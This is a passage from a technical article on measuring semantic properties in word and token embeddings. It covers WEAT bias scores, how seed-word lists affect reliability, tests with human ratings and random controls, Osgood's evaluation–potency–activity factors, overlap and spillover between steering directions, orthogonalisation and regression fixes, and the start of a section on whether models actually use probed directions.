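The Word Embedding Association Test treats scores of this kind as a measure of bias. Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, modelled it on the Implicit Association Test, which infers people's associations from their reaction times. The test needs two lists of target words, X and Y, such as male and female names, and two lists of attribute words, A and B, such as words for careers and for family. Each target word w gets the score

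s(w) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

If all vectors have length one, this is the dot product of w with a difference of means, so the test is another case of scoring words against a direction. It then compares the two target lists:

effect size = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A permutation test, which shuffles the target words between X and Y, gives the p-value. Because the standard deviation covers both lists, the effect size cannot exceed 2, which it reaches when all words on the same list have the same score. A large effect size means that the lists' scores hardly overlap, but the gap between them can still be small. Two lists that differ by only 0.01 in cosine can have an effect size near 2.

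In GloVe, flower names were more strongly associated with pleasant words than insect names were, with an effect size of 1.50. Caliskan and colleagues also found known human biases about race and gender in the embeddings. They note that some associations are morally neutral (flowers and insects), some are problematic, and some are "simply veridical" (such as those that reflect how many women and men work in an occupation). The formula is the same in all three cases, so a high score alone does not establish prejudice.

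The score can also depend on things other than attitudes. *Regional Negative Bias in Word Embeddings Predicts Racial Animus* (2022) finds that the test's results correlate with measures of racial animus, but that how often Black names occur in the text relative to White names explains all of these correlations. The geometry of the space also affects the result. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) ran ten standard versions of the test on seven models, and whitening changed whether the result was significant in over 30% of the 70 cases.

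Even a sound measure of associations in the vectors may not predict what a model writes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applied the test to job advertisements and found effect sizes of 1.01 to 1.45 for gender stereotypes. It treats this result as indirect evidence because the vectors came from embedding models, not from the chat models whose hiring decisions it examined. Hodel and colleagues report that no earlier measure based on embeddings or output probabilities had shown a strong relationship with associations in generated text. Their own probability-based score had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the pleasantness ratings that the chat model Mistral-7B-Instruct gave when asked, though most of the words compared were unrelated to social groups.

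## How much do the rankings depend on the chosen words?

Two reasonable lists of seed words for the same property can produce different rankings. Take the invented three-entry vectors from earlier, where kind–cruel and loving–hateful defined kindness, and add a third pair, sweet = (4, 1, 5) with bitter = (1, 1, 1). Using each pair alone as the direction gives these cosine similarities:

| Seed pair | gentle | table | torture |
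|---|---|---|---|
| kind–cruel | 0.73 | 0.00 | -0.73 |
| loving–hateful | 0.93 | 0.00 | -0.13 |
| sweet–bitter | 0.93 | -0.22 | 0.13 |

On the sweet–bitter direction, "torture" ranks above "table". Averaging over several word pairs reduces such effects, but the average still depends on which pairs the researcher chose.

### Seed lists in published research

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 seed lists from 18 highly cited papers on measuring bias in text. Seven of the papers reused lists from earlier work, and some gave no reason for their choice. Several lists already contained the associations they were supposed to measure. A list for domestic work contained "mom" and "mum", so comparing domestic work with gender would be partly circular. A list for ugliness contained "fat" and "wrinkled".

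To see how much the choice matters, they imagined a scholar asking whether reviews of romance novels portray women more negatively than reviews of history books and biographies. They trained word embeddings on each set of reviews and measured the cosine similarity between an average of unpleasant words and each of six published lists of words for women. All six lists gave similar results in the romance reviews, but they varied widely in the history and biography reviews, so the two genres looked alike or very different depending on the list.

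Some of this variation reflects real differences between the word lists. One list labeled "female" starts with "woman", "women" and "she", and another with "baker", "counselor" and "nanny". The second is a list of occupations, so there is no reason to expect it to score like the first.

In *[Re] Badder Seeds* (2022), van der Togt, Rosati and colleagues rewrote the experiments from scratch because the original code was not public. They again found that word lists for women differed greatly in their similarity to unpleasantness. Antoniak and Mimno had also found in Wikipedia text that a single direction captures the contrast between two lists less well if the lists have similar average vectors. The reproduction confirmed this for Wikipedia and the New York Times, but in the book reviews the relationship was almost absent or slightly reversed.

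How the seed words are paired can also matter. When Antoniak and Mimno shuffled the partners in a list of gender pairs, principal component analysis no longer produced one dominant direction. When they shuffled pairs for social class, the first component instead explained more of the variance. A plain average of the differences avoids this problem because it equals the difference of means, whatever the pairing. If each difference is first scaled to length one, the pairing has some effect again.

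### Retraining, scoring rules and word choice

Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, separated three sources of inconsistency. They used 23 gender pairs, such as father–mother, three bodies of text and two training algorithms. For each combination of text and algorithm, they trained 32 embeddings that differed only in the random seed.

Retraining mattered little. Du and colleagues measured agreement between the 32 embeddings with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 if repeated measurements are identical. It was above 0.6 for most words. For one algorithm trained on Wikipedia, it fell below 0.5 for only 0.01% of the 10,000 most common English words but 0.1% of the full vocabulary, so rare words are riskier. Antoniak and Mimno (2018), in *Evaluating the Stability of Embedding-based Word Similarities*, advise averaging over several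 embeddings trained on resampled text, especially if there is little text. This averaging is necessary for claims about the culture that produced the text, but not for claims about one particular language model.

The choice of scoring rule mattered more. For a token t and a gender pair m and f, Du and colleagues compared

- the difference of cosines, cos(t, m) − cos(t, f),
- the projection score on m − f, and
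- the share of male-leaning words minus the share of female-leaning words among the token's 100 nearest neighbours.

For most words, the intraclass correlation between the three rules was low, but this measures whether the rules agree on how one word scores on each of the 23 pairs. A ranking compares different words, so the correlations between the rules' scores for target words are more relevant. These were 0.92 between the difference of cosines and the projection score, 0.90 between the difference of cosines and the neighbour count, and 0.84 between the projection score and the neighbour count. For a single pair and vectors of length one, the difference of cosines and the projection score give identical rankings.

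For consistency between words, Du and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, a standard measure for questionnaires. If k items vary equally and have an average correlation of r with each other, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Alpha was at least 0.7 for the gender pairs in most settings, which is conventionally acceptable. But with 23 pairs, an average correlation of 0.09 is enough to reach 0.7. A good alpha is therefore evidence that the average of many pairs is reliable, but very little evidence that any single pair is. Consistency also depended on the text. A list of mathematics words was consistent in posts from a science forum, but in posts from a history forum its alpha was low and varied greatly with the algorithm and scoring rule.

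### Testing a seed list

Four diagnostics need only the embeddings and the seed words, plus some random words in one case.

**Coherence.** Antoniak and Mimno compute it as follows:

1. Compute a direction from the two seed lists.
2. Rank the whole vocabulary by cosine similarity to it.
3. Take the mean rank of each list, and scale the difference between the two to lie between 0 and 1.

In Wikipedia text, a pair of female and male lists of family words, such as "sister" and "brother", scored 0.91. Another female and male pair, with words like "countrywoman" and "wizards", scored only 0.38. Lists of Black and White surnames scored 0.05, partly because both contained "Harris" and "Robinson". A low score is a clear warning, but a high score is only weak evidence that the lists are good, because the seed words were used to compute the direction that separates them. For example, two automatically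 generated lists that aren't opposites, one of distances ("mile", "yards") and one starting with "example" and "instance", scored 1.00 after rounding.

**Leave-one-out consistency.** Lucy, Tadimeti and Bamman (2022), in *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes*, remove this circularity:

1. Leave out one seed word and compute the direction from the others.
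2. Compute the cosine similarity of the omitted word with this direction, and reverse the sign if the word belongs to the negative pole.
3. Repeat for every seed word and average the results for each pole.

Lucy and colleagues call a direction consistent if neither average is negative. Even on this lenient test, only 503 of 723 directions built from dictionary antonyms passed in GloVe. East–west and left-handed–right-handed were among the worst, and their opposites appear in much the same contexts. With BERT activations, 393 directions passed. The number rose to 512 after they standardised the activations and kept only sentences in which BERT gave synonyms of the seed word a higher probability than antonyms. Three annotators judged how well the top adjectives from each method described groups of occupations, and they preferred the methods with higher average consistency.

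**Agreement between pairs.** If all pairs express the same property, their differences should be roughly parallel. Boutyline and Johnston proposed a measure of this in 2023 called PairDir, the average cosine between the differences of different pairs. They report that it explains the accuracy of directions better than other reliability measures. An example in text2map's *Juxtaposing “Anchor” Terms*, a guide to a software package for text analysis, tests eight pairs for softness in word vectors trained on Google News:

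| Pair | Average cosine with the other pairs |
|---|---|
| soft–hard | 0.30 |
| softest–hardest | 0.26 |
| softer–harder | 0.23 |
| supple–tough | 0.19 |
| fluffy–firm | 0.14 |
| pliable–rigid | 0.12 |
| mushy–solid | 0.11 |
| delicate–dense | 0.00 |

The average cosine between pairs, c, is 0.17 overall, which we can use to estimate how much the direction would change with a new list. Suppose that each difference, scaled to length one, is the sum of a shared part and an independent error. Then directions from two separate lists of k pairs have an expected cosine of about kc / (1 + (k − 1)c), which is the same formula as alpha. For eight pairs this gives 0.62, and if the token vectors are evenly spread, the two sets of scores would also have a correlation of about 0.62. Reaching 0.8 would take about 20 pairs per list. These figures are optimistic because three of the eight pairs are forms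 of "soft" and "hard", so their errors are not independent, and such near-duplicates also raise the PairDir score.

To replace "delicate", Boutyline and Johnston scored about 100,000 other words and read through the top 100. Reading them is essential because a high-scoring word can be a poor opposite. In the text2map guide, the highest-scoring of 100 random words tried opposite "dense" was "vomitous". After such a search, a higher PairDir is also no longer independent evidence that the list is good, because the words were chosen for their scores.

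**Replacement by random words.** In *A Simulation-Based Slope Metric for Anchor List Reliability in Word Embedding Spaces* (2025; published in *Sociological Methodology* in 2026), Taylor, Stoltz and colleagues simulate a series of documents that starts with mostly seed words and gradually shifts to random words. A regression then measures how steeply the documents' similarity to the direction falls, and a steeper slope indicates a more reliable list. Unlike PairDir, the method also works for a property with only one pole, as the documentation of text2map's function *test_anchors* notes. But random words are an easy comparison, so even a list that mixes kindness with politeness could produce a steep slope.

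All four diagnostics test whether the seed words agree with each other, so they cannot detect an error that the seed words share, such as a difference in word frequency between the poles.

### Adding human ratings

Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried to repair poor seed lists with ratings. They used the ratings of animals, cities and other categories by Grand and colleagues, and fitted a direction f by minimising

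J = Σᵢ (tᵢ · f − c rᵢ − b)²

where tᵢ is a word's vector, rᵢ its average rating, and c and b are constants that adjust the scale. They then added the seed words in two ways. One treats them as extra rated words, with ratings beyond the highest and lowest real ones. The other adds a penalty that grows as f turns away from the seed direction.

They fitted each direction to four fifths of the words in a category and tested it on the rest, rotating until every word had served as a test word. The score is the share of word pairs in the right order:

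| Direction from | GloVe | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed words alone | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Ratings alone | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Ratings, seeds as rated words | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Ratings, penalty for leaving the seed direction | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Ratings with both additions | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

Ranking words by frequency scored 0.58, and ranking them randomly scored 0.49. The full combination beat the seed direction in all 50 pairings of category and property. It gained an average of 27 percentage points in the fifth of pairings where seeds did worst, compared with 2 where they did best. For US states ranked by cost, the score rose from 0.46 to 0.83, while for names ranked by gender it stayed at 0.87. The seed directions were already good for two further properties, formality and complexity. On these, the combination did slightly worse than seeds when using GloVe,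 but better in three of four tests using BERT and RoBERTa.

The improvement from 0.64 to 0.80 is partly an effect of the scoring. Erk and Apidianaki count pairs of one test word and one training word as well as pairs of test words. With 50 words, of which 10 are test words, there are 400 mixed pairs and 45 pairs of test words. The mixed pairs favor a fitted direction over a seed direction, because fitting can put the training words almost exactly in their right places. Even if a fitted direction contained no information about the test words and put them all in the middle, it would order about 75% of the mixed pairs correctly on average, ranging from half for a word that belongs at either end to all for a word that belongs in the middle.

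Neu, Dillon and Erk, in *Rating-based property axes*, report results for the same ratings with and without mixed pairs. With mixed pairs included, the combination scored 0.78 and the seed direction 0.63. On pairs of test words alone, the scores were 0.70 and 0.63. Ratings do help, but the gain is closer to the 7 points measured on test words alone.

### Why scrambled ratings fit perfectly

Directions fitted to ratings alone matched the training words perfectly but did badly on test words. To find out why, Erk and Apidianaki shuffled the ratings among the words, so that "mouse" might get the size rating of "whale". In every case, they still found a direction that matched the ratings perfectly.

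Counting explains this result. Fitting a direction w and a constant b to n ratings means solving n equations,

w · tᵢ + b = rᵢ

For vectors with D entries, there are D + 1 unknowns. If the number of rated tokens, n, is at most D + 1 and the vectors have no special alignment, a solution exists whatever the ratings are. For example, if the tokens (1, 0) and (0, 1) have ratings 3 and 7, the direction (3, 7) fits them exactly, and if you swap the ratings, (7, 3) does. With 50 animals and 300-dimensional GloVe vectors, there are 50 equations for 301 unknowns, so infinitely many directions reproduce the ratings. These directions give different scores to any new animal whose vector is not a combination of the old ones. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, you can fit any ratings of up to 4,097 tokens in this way.

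Adding more words reduces the problem only gradually. With 300 dimensions and 1,001 randomly rated words, ordinary regression still explains 30% of the variation in the training words' ratings on average, equivalent to a correlation of 0.55.

For labels instead of ratings, a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives the corresponding count. Of the 2ᴺ ways to label N points as positive or negative, a linear classifier with a constant term can separate

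C = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose D) ]

again provided that the points have no special alignment. Three points in a plane allow all 8 labellings. Four points allow 14 of 16, and the two exceptions put opposite corners of a square in the same class. In general, every labelling is separable up to N = D + 1, and exactly half are at N = 2(D + 1). Beyond that the share falls fast. With 300 dimensions, a classifier can separate any labelling of 301 words and half of the labellings of 602 words, but only about one in 10,000 labellings of 700 words. A probe that perfectly separates 100 kind words from 100 cruel ones in such a space has therefore shown nothing about kindness.

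Overfitting probably doesn't fully explain why ratings alone scored 0.54. Neu and colleagues replaced the formula for J with a ranking loss, which only requires a higher-rated word to score higher by some minimum margin. Without seed words, the ranking loss ordered 0.70 of the test pairs correctly. They also used ratings of 1,200 nouns for properties such as being alive. Here the ranking loss ordered 0.78 of the pairs correctly and the formula for J only 0.52, even though the roughly 960 training nouns far outnumber the 300 dimensions. A possible reason is that, if the fit also adjusts c and b, setting f, c and b to zero makes J zero without ordering any words. The margin in the ranking loss prevents this.

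### Held-out words and control tasks

A perfect fit to the training words may mean nothing, so a fitted direction should be tested on words that were not used to fit it. With token embeddings, all forms of a word should go on the same side of the train-test split, because the vocabulary may contain "kind", "Kind" and "kind" with a leading space as separate tokens with similar vectors. If one form is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can classify the test token correctly just because its vector is similar to the training token's.

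Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to measure how much a probe can memorise. They give each word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, and train the probe to predict these labels from activations. Because the labels have no meaning, the probe can succeed only by memorising words. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 97% accuracy on real labels and 95% on random ones would be a poor guide to what the activations represent.

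Activations need this control because the same word often occurs in both the training and test texts. For token embeddings, scrambling the labels checks whether the training and test words are properly separated. If they are, accuracy on the test words should average out to chance over many shuffles. A clearly higher average means that information has leaked from the training words to the test words.

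### A protocol for choosing and reporting seed words

Suppose that a researcher wants to rank a language model's tokens by kindness.

1. Define the property in a sentence before computing any scores, for example "willingness to help others rather than hurt them". The definition decides whether "polite" belongs on the list.
2. Collect pairs of opposites from two independent sources, such as a thesaurus and a survey. Keep words that are single tokens in the model, and match the words in each pair for part of speech and frequency. Drop words with a common second meaning. "Kind" itself is a doubtful seed word, because it often means "type".
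3. Set aside some pairs from both sources as test words. The rest form two seed lists, one per source. Keep related forms such as "cruel" and "cruelty" together.
4. Compute a direction from each seed list, and report the cosine between the two directions and the correlation between their rankings. If PairDir is 0.17, two lists of ten pairs should give a cosine of about 0.67. A much lower value suggests that the sources describe different properties.
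5. Run the leave-one-out test. Remove a failing word only if it doesn't fit the definition, and report the results with and without it.
6. Merge the two lists, compute the final direction and score the test words. Report how often the kind word in a pair scores higher than its opposite, and compare this with the random baselines described earlier.
7. Draw a new list of the same length at random from the seed pairs, allowing repeats, and recompute the ranking. Do this a thousand times. If "gentle" outranks "generous" in only 60% of the runs, their order depends on the seed words and deserves no interpretation. *Bias Silhouette Analysis* likewise tests word lists by rerunning a bias measure on many subsets.
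8. If the direction is fitted to ratings, choose the penalty using the training words only, and count only pairs in which both words are held out. Repeat the whole procedure with scrambled ratings.
9. Publish the definition, every seed word with its source, the rejected words with the reasons, the exact form of each token, the model version, and the formulas for the direction and the score.

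## Can one property be measured without picking up others?

A direction built from carefully chosen kind and cruel words may still measure something besides kindness, because people who call a word kind usually also call it good, honest and pleasant. Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1950s, when they asked people to rate the same words on many scales.

### Osgood's three factors

The semantic differential is a questionnaire on which people place a word on seven-step scales between opposite adjectives, such as rough and smooth. *The Measurement of Meaning* (Osgood, Suci and Tannenbaum, 1957) treats each scale as a straight line through the origin of a "semantic space" and a rating as the projection of a word's position onto that line. Scoring tokens against directions uses the same geometry, with a model's vectors in place of people's ratings.

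In the first large study, 100 students rated 20 concepts, among them "lady", "sin" and "tornado", on 50 scales. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying variables, or factors, that could account for the correlations between the scales. Three factors made sense. Evaluation (good–bad) accounted for 33.8% of the variance in the ratings, potency (strong–weak) for 7.6% and activity (fast–slow) for 6.2%. A scale's loading is its correlation with a factor:

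| Scale | Evaluation | Potency | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| kind–cruel | 0.82 | -0.10 | -0.18 |
| honest–dishonest | 0.85 | 0.07 | -0.02 |
| brave–cowardly | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| rugged–delicate | -0.42 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| fast–slow | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

Because the factors are uncorrelated, the correlation they imply between two scales is the sum of the products of the scales' loadings on each factor. This correlation is 0.69 between kind–cruel and honest–dishonest, and -0.12 between kind–cruel and fast–slow. A questionnaire about kindness therefore largely measures goodness.

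The large share for evaluation partly reflects how Osgood and his co-authors chose the scales. They took the adjectives that students most often gave in response to nouns, and nearly half of the 50 most frequent were evaluative. But they found the same main factors when they changed the raters, the concepts and the method, and they found few scales free of evaluation.

Later researchers have disagreed about whether such correlations come from the words themselves or from raters confusing the scales. *Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2026) discusses two large collections of ratings for valence, arousal and dominance, the emotional counterparts of evaluation, activity and potency. Valence and dominance correlate at 0.72 in a collection of nearly 14,000 words and at 0.49 in one of over 20,000. The creator of the larger collection suspected that raters in the other study had not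 understood the difference between valence and dominance. Dodds and colleagues think the correlation is real, and they propose power, danger and structure as better axes. They also criticize how studies describe their scales to raters. One study listed "bored" at the unhappy end of its valence scale, although boredom also involves low arousal. A seed list with "bored" at its unhappy pole would have the same problem.

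### The same overlaps in token embeddings

Kozlowski and colleagues looked for this structure in language models by scoring their 301 words on 28 directions and running a principal component analysis on the scores. The first three components explained between 40 and 55% of the variance. If the 28 sets of scores were unrelated, three components would explain 11%, or about 17% allowing for chance correlations in a sample of 301 words. The variance in the survey ratings was even more concentrated.

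Properties that go together in the survey also tend to go together in the models. In Gemma 3 12B, the correlations between scores on different scales closely followed those between the human ratings (r = 0.82, or 0.73 with scores for the whole vocabulary). Scores can correlate because of the tokens in the sample, even if the directions do not overlap, so Kozlowski and colleagues also computed the cosines between directions. Many were below 0.05, but many were between 0.1 and 0.3. The correlation between these cosines and the survey's correlations was 0.76.

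In both the survey and the models, the first component is Osgood's evaluation factor and the third roughly corresponds to his activity factor. The second looks like his potency factor only in the survey ratings, where "lazy" and "soft" are at one end and "sword" and "army" at the other. In the Gemma models, it runs from "plain" and "slow" to "spicy" and "fiery", which Kozlowski and colleagues call "vibrancy".

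The survey and the models used the same scales and words, so the choice of scales doesn't explain why potency is missing. Potency may be spread over several components, since components with similar variance easily mix. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) reports such a mixture in Gemma 2 27B. It used vectors for 171 emotions, computed from the model's activations on short stories. The second and third components accounted for 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance, and together they predicted human ratings of arousal better (0.75) than the second alone (0.67).

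Hollowell also repeated the analysis with static token embeddings instead of activations. The correlation with human ratings was 0.48 for valence but only 0.18 for arousal. If the embeddings carry little information about a property, a direction for it will mostly measure whatever else its seed words have in common.

### Shifting a token along one direction

Overlapping directions matter for interventions as well as for measurement. To find out whether making a word more beautiful also makes it kinder, Kozlowski and colleagues proceeded as follows:

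1. Ask the model whether it associates "winter" more with "kind" or with "cruel", and supply the beginning of an answer so that the next word should be one of the two.
2. Divide the probability of "kind" by the sum of the probabilities of "kind" and "cruel". Repeat this with all ten antonym pairs for the property, in both orders, and average the results.
3. Add a vector along the ugly-to-beautiful direction to the token embedding of "winter". Its length is 0.35 times that of the embedding, which in preliminary tests left the word's meaning and the model's answers intact.
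4. Rescale the new embedding to its original length.
5. Ask the same questions again. The change in the average is the off-target effect of beauty on kindness.

They did this for every word and every pair of properties. In all the Gemma, Llama and Qwen models they tested, off-target effects grew roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned pairs, the effect averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma 3 model, which has 1 billion parameters, and was smaller in the 12-billion and 27-billion-parameter models.

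Simple geometry predicts this proportionality. Let a and b be directions of length one, and add c times a to a token t. The projection on b becomes

(t + ca) · b = t · b + c (a · b) = t · b + c cos(a, b)

so the spillover is c cos(a, b). Restoring the length then multiplies every projection by ‖t‖ / ‖t + ca‖, where

‖t + ca‖ = √(‖t‖² + 2c (t · a) + c²)

Take a token of length 1 that scores 0 on beauty and -0.05 on kindness, and let c = 0.35. Its length after the shift is √(1 + 0.1225) = 1.059, and its beauty score rises to 0.35 / 1.059 = 0.33. Its kindness score depends on the overlap:

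| Cosine between beauty and kindness | Kindness after the shift | Kindness with length restored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | -0.050 | -0.047 |
| 0.1 | -0.015 | -0.014 |
| 0.3 | 0.055 | 0.052 |

With a cosine of 0.3, the token goes from slightly cruel to slightly kind. This shift is very large, because cosines between tokens in the embedding tables discussed earlier had a standard deviation of only 0.02 to 0.03. A score of 0.33 is far outside the usual range.

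The model's answers could also change because later layers have learned that beautiful things tend to be kind. If "winter" were made more beautiful, the model would then rate it as kinder even if the two directions were at right angles. Because the cosines closely follow the human correlations, this explanation and spillover both predict larger effects for more closely aligned pairs. Repeating the experiment with the kindness component removed from the beauty direction would help to tell them apart.

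Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, computed valence and arousal directions from activations, made them exactly orthogonal, and added them to the activations while the model wrote. A separate program then rated the text from 1 to 5. Pushing towards positive valence raised arousal by 0.49, and pushing towards negative valence raised it by 0.22. Linear spillover cannot explain both increases, because it would change sign when the push is reversed. Sun and colleagues point to human ratings, in which very pleasant and very unpleasant words both score as more arousing than neutral ones.

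### Crowding or related meanings?

The directions for two properties may overlap because the space represents more properties than it has dimensions (superposition), or because the properties are related, in which case the overlap is part of what the model has learned about them.

Interference between randomly placed directions should produce small cosines of either sign, unrelated to meaning. Many of the cosines that Kozlowski and colleagues found are too large to be explained this way. The cosines also have a correlation of 0.76 with the human ratings in the survey, so the ratings account for 58% of the variation in the cosines. The other 42% could come from interference, noise from short seed lists and real differences between models and people.

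Hollowell offers what looks like even stronger evidence. On 723 documents outside the story collection, pairs of emotion vectors with a high cosine also tended to be active on the same words. Across all 14,535 pairs, the correlation between cosine and joint activity was 0.907. But activity here means the projection of an activation on an emotion vector, so part of the agreement is automatic. For directions a and b and vectors with covariance matrix Σ, the correlation between the two sets of scores is

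corr = aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa × bᵀΣb)

If the vectors are spread evenly in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity matrix and this is the cosine between a and b, whatever the text is about. The comparison with a survey is better evidence because the survey ratings don't come from the model.

Training may also produce meaningful overlaps because they are useful. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued in 1986 that overlapping representations let a network generalise, since what it learns about one thing carries over to related things. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates a related benefit in a small network. The network received a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage, compressed it into a much shorter vector, and then tried to reconstruct it. "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, so if their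 directions overlap, the presence of "December" correctly raises the network's estimate for "Christmas". The network reconstructed "Beatles" badly when given that word alone, but the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it.

The same network also had harmful interference. Words related to "Beatles" produced a false signal when "Beatles" itself was absent, and a cutoff at the output suppressed it. Words clustered clearly by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions but less clearly when it had 800, unless training also penalised large weights. Crowding and related meanings therefore both contributed to the overlap in this network. A shortage of dimensions made directions overlap, and the statistics of the text determined which ones did. Prieto and colleagues note that their network is much simpler than a language model, but the result fits both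 the meaningful pattern of cosines in Gemma 3 and the smaller off-target effects in its larger versions.

An overlap between two properties may be unwanted even if it accurately reflects the training text. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the overlap between sentiment and toxicity as possibly inherent, because toxic text usually has negative sentiment. It describes the overlap between gender and profession in word embeddings as a spurious correlation. Both overlaps reflect patterns in text, so whether to remove one depends on what the scores are for.

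### Making directions orthogonal

The most direct remedy subtracts from a the part that lies along b:

a′ = a − (a · b) b

Because a′ · b = 0, shifting a token along a′ no longer changes its projection on b. If the cosine between a and b is 0.3, taking out the component along b removes 9% of the squared length of a.

Orthogonalising works well when the unwanted part is unrelated to the property. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) describes a steering vector for making models write analogies. At high strength, it made them repeat the word "imagine" endlessly. The unembedding vector for "imagine" accounted for about 10% of the steering vector's length in a Gemma model and 8% in a Llama model. Projecting out the directions of "imagine" and other troublesome tokens shortened the steering vector by only 1 to 5%. It still produced analogies, and the repetition stopped.

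Hollowell, following an earlier study of Claude, removed a set of directions from the emotion vectors at once. The set consisted of the main components of the model's activations on emotionally neutral dialogues, with enough components to explain half the variance in those activations. This removed 18% of the emotion vectors' variance. Neutral text suits this purpose because emotion hardly varies in it, so the directions should contain little of the emotional meaning that the vectors are supposed to measure.

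Kindness and goodness are harder to separate. In Osgood's data, evaluation accounts for 0.82², or 67%, of the variance in ratings of kind–cruel. Removing it would leave a third, some of which is noise in the ratings. The rest distinguishes kind things from other good things, and few people would call that kindness. The result also depends on which direction you keep, because orthogonalising kindness against goodness assigns everything they share to goodness, and the reverse assigns it to kindness.

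Orthogonal directions can still give correlated scores, as the formula with Σ implies. Suppose that kindness and beauty are at right angles and that four tokens have these projection scores:

| Token | Kindness | Beauty | Kindness after regression on beauty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| B | 1 | 2 | -0.6 |
| C | -1 | -2 | 0.6 |
| D | -2 | -1 | -1.2 |

Kindness and beauty scores have a correlation of 0.8, and orthogonalising the directions changes nothing because they are already orthogonal. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) therefore treats directions as separate if steering with them has distinguishable effects on the model's output, whether or not they are orthogonal.

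### Regression on several scores

Regression removes the correlation itself. We predict each token's kindness score from its beauty score and keep the residual, the part that the prediction misses:

residual = kindness − (intercept + slope × beauty)

In the example, the intercept is 0 and the slope is 0.8, which gives the last column of the table. The residuals are uncorrelated with beauty, but token C, which is unkind, now ranks above token B, which is kind. This is because the residual measures how much kinder a token is than its beauty predicts, which may be useful but is not the same as how kind the token is.

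Regression can also remove too little. If the beauty score correlates at 0.5 with how beautiful people find a word, it captures only a quarter of the variation in perceived beauty, and the rest can still affect the residual. For words that people have rated, regressing on the ratings is better. Hollowell did this after noticing that 93 of the 171 emotions lay on the negative side of the valence component. A regression on human valence ratings, available for 161 of the emotions, showed no tendency for the model to place emotions lower than the ratings predicted. The negative tilt came from the list, which contains more unpleasant emotions than pleasant ones.

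A researcher can control for several confounds at once by regressing the kindness score on all of their scores and keeping the residual. The better the confounds predict the kindness score, the less of its variance remains. If their multiple correlation with the kindness score is 0.9, the residual has only 19% of the original variance, and noise makes up a larger share of the residual than of the original score.

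### Matched word lists

Instead of correcting the scores, a researcher can choose seed words that differ in kindness but not in the confound. For a difference of means, the overlap with b is

(μ⁺ − μ⁻) · b = mean score of the kind words on b − mean score of the cruel words on b

If the kind and cruel words have the same average beauty score, the direction computed from them is exactly orthogonal to the beauty direction, so matching words on the model's scores is another way to orthogonalise. Matching on human ratings adds independent information because it doesn't rely on the beauty direction being right.

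The two words in a pair can differ on other properties, as long as those differences cancel across the list of pairs. To measure potency without evaluation, we can combine brave–cowardly, which loads 0.66 on evaluation and 0.44 on potency, with rugged–delicate, which loads -0.42 on evaluation and 0.60 on potency. Their average loadings are 0.12 on evaluation and 0.52 on potency. Brave is both better and stronger than cowardly, while rugged is stronger but less nice than delicate, so averaging the pairs leaves mostly strength.

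Kindness offers fewer such pairs. Matching the pairs on goodness would require words for kindness that people don't admire, such as "lenient" or "indulgent", and words for harshness that they do, such as "strict". A direction built from these words might measure leniency instead. The list would also be shorter, which makes the direction less reliable. If the pairs agree as closely as the softness pairs did, the expected cosine between directions built from two separate lists falls from 0.67 with ten pairs per list to 0.51 with five.

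### Checking what a direction measures

A researcher can also check how specific a direction is without changing it, by correlating its scores with ratings of other properties. Hollowell's first two components measured different things. The first correlated at 0.72 with human ratings of pleasure and -0.13 with arousal, while the second correlated at -0.02 with pleasure and 0.67 with arousal.

A direction can agree with ratings of the intended property even if it measures a different one. Suppose that people's ratings of kindness and beauty correlate at 0.7, and that a direction measures only beauty, correlating at 0.6 with the beauty ratings. If its errors are unrelated to kindness, it will still correlate at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 with the kindness ratings, which is within the range of 0.3 to 0.7 that Kozlowski and colleagues found for directions and their intended scales. A kindness direction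 should therefore agree better with ratings of kindness than with ratings of beauty or goodness, and a study should report all these correlations.

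## Does the model use the directions that we find?

A direction can predict a property perfectly even if the model never uses that direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives a minimal example in which each vector contains a property y twice, as (y, y). A probe may put all its weight on the first entry and predict y perfectly. Changing that entry has no effect on the output if the next layer uses only the second entry. But if the next layer uses only the first, deleting it ruins the output, even though the vector still contains y.

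A model's activations can also contain information that its answer doesn't reflect. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a probe could recover from a model's activations which of two things causes the other, but the model's yes-or-no answer didn't express it. We therefore have to intervene on a direction to find out whether the model uses it.

### First letters in GPT-J

MW and JB used the 26 first-letter probes described earlier to intervene on GPT-J's token embeddings. Spelling is a convenient test because the right answer is always clear. How the model spells is also a puzzle, since its input doesn't include the letters in each token.

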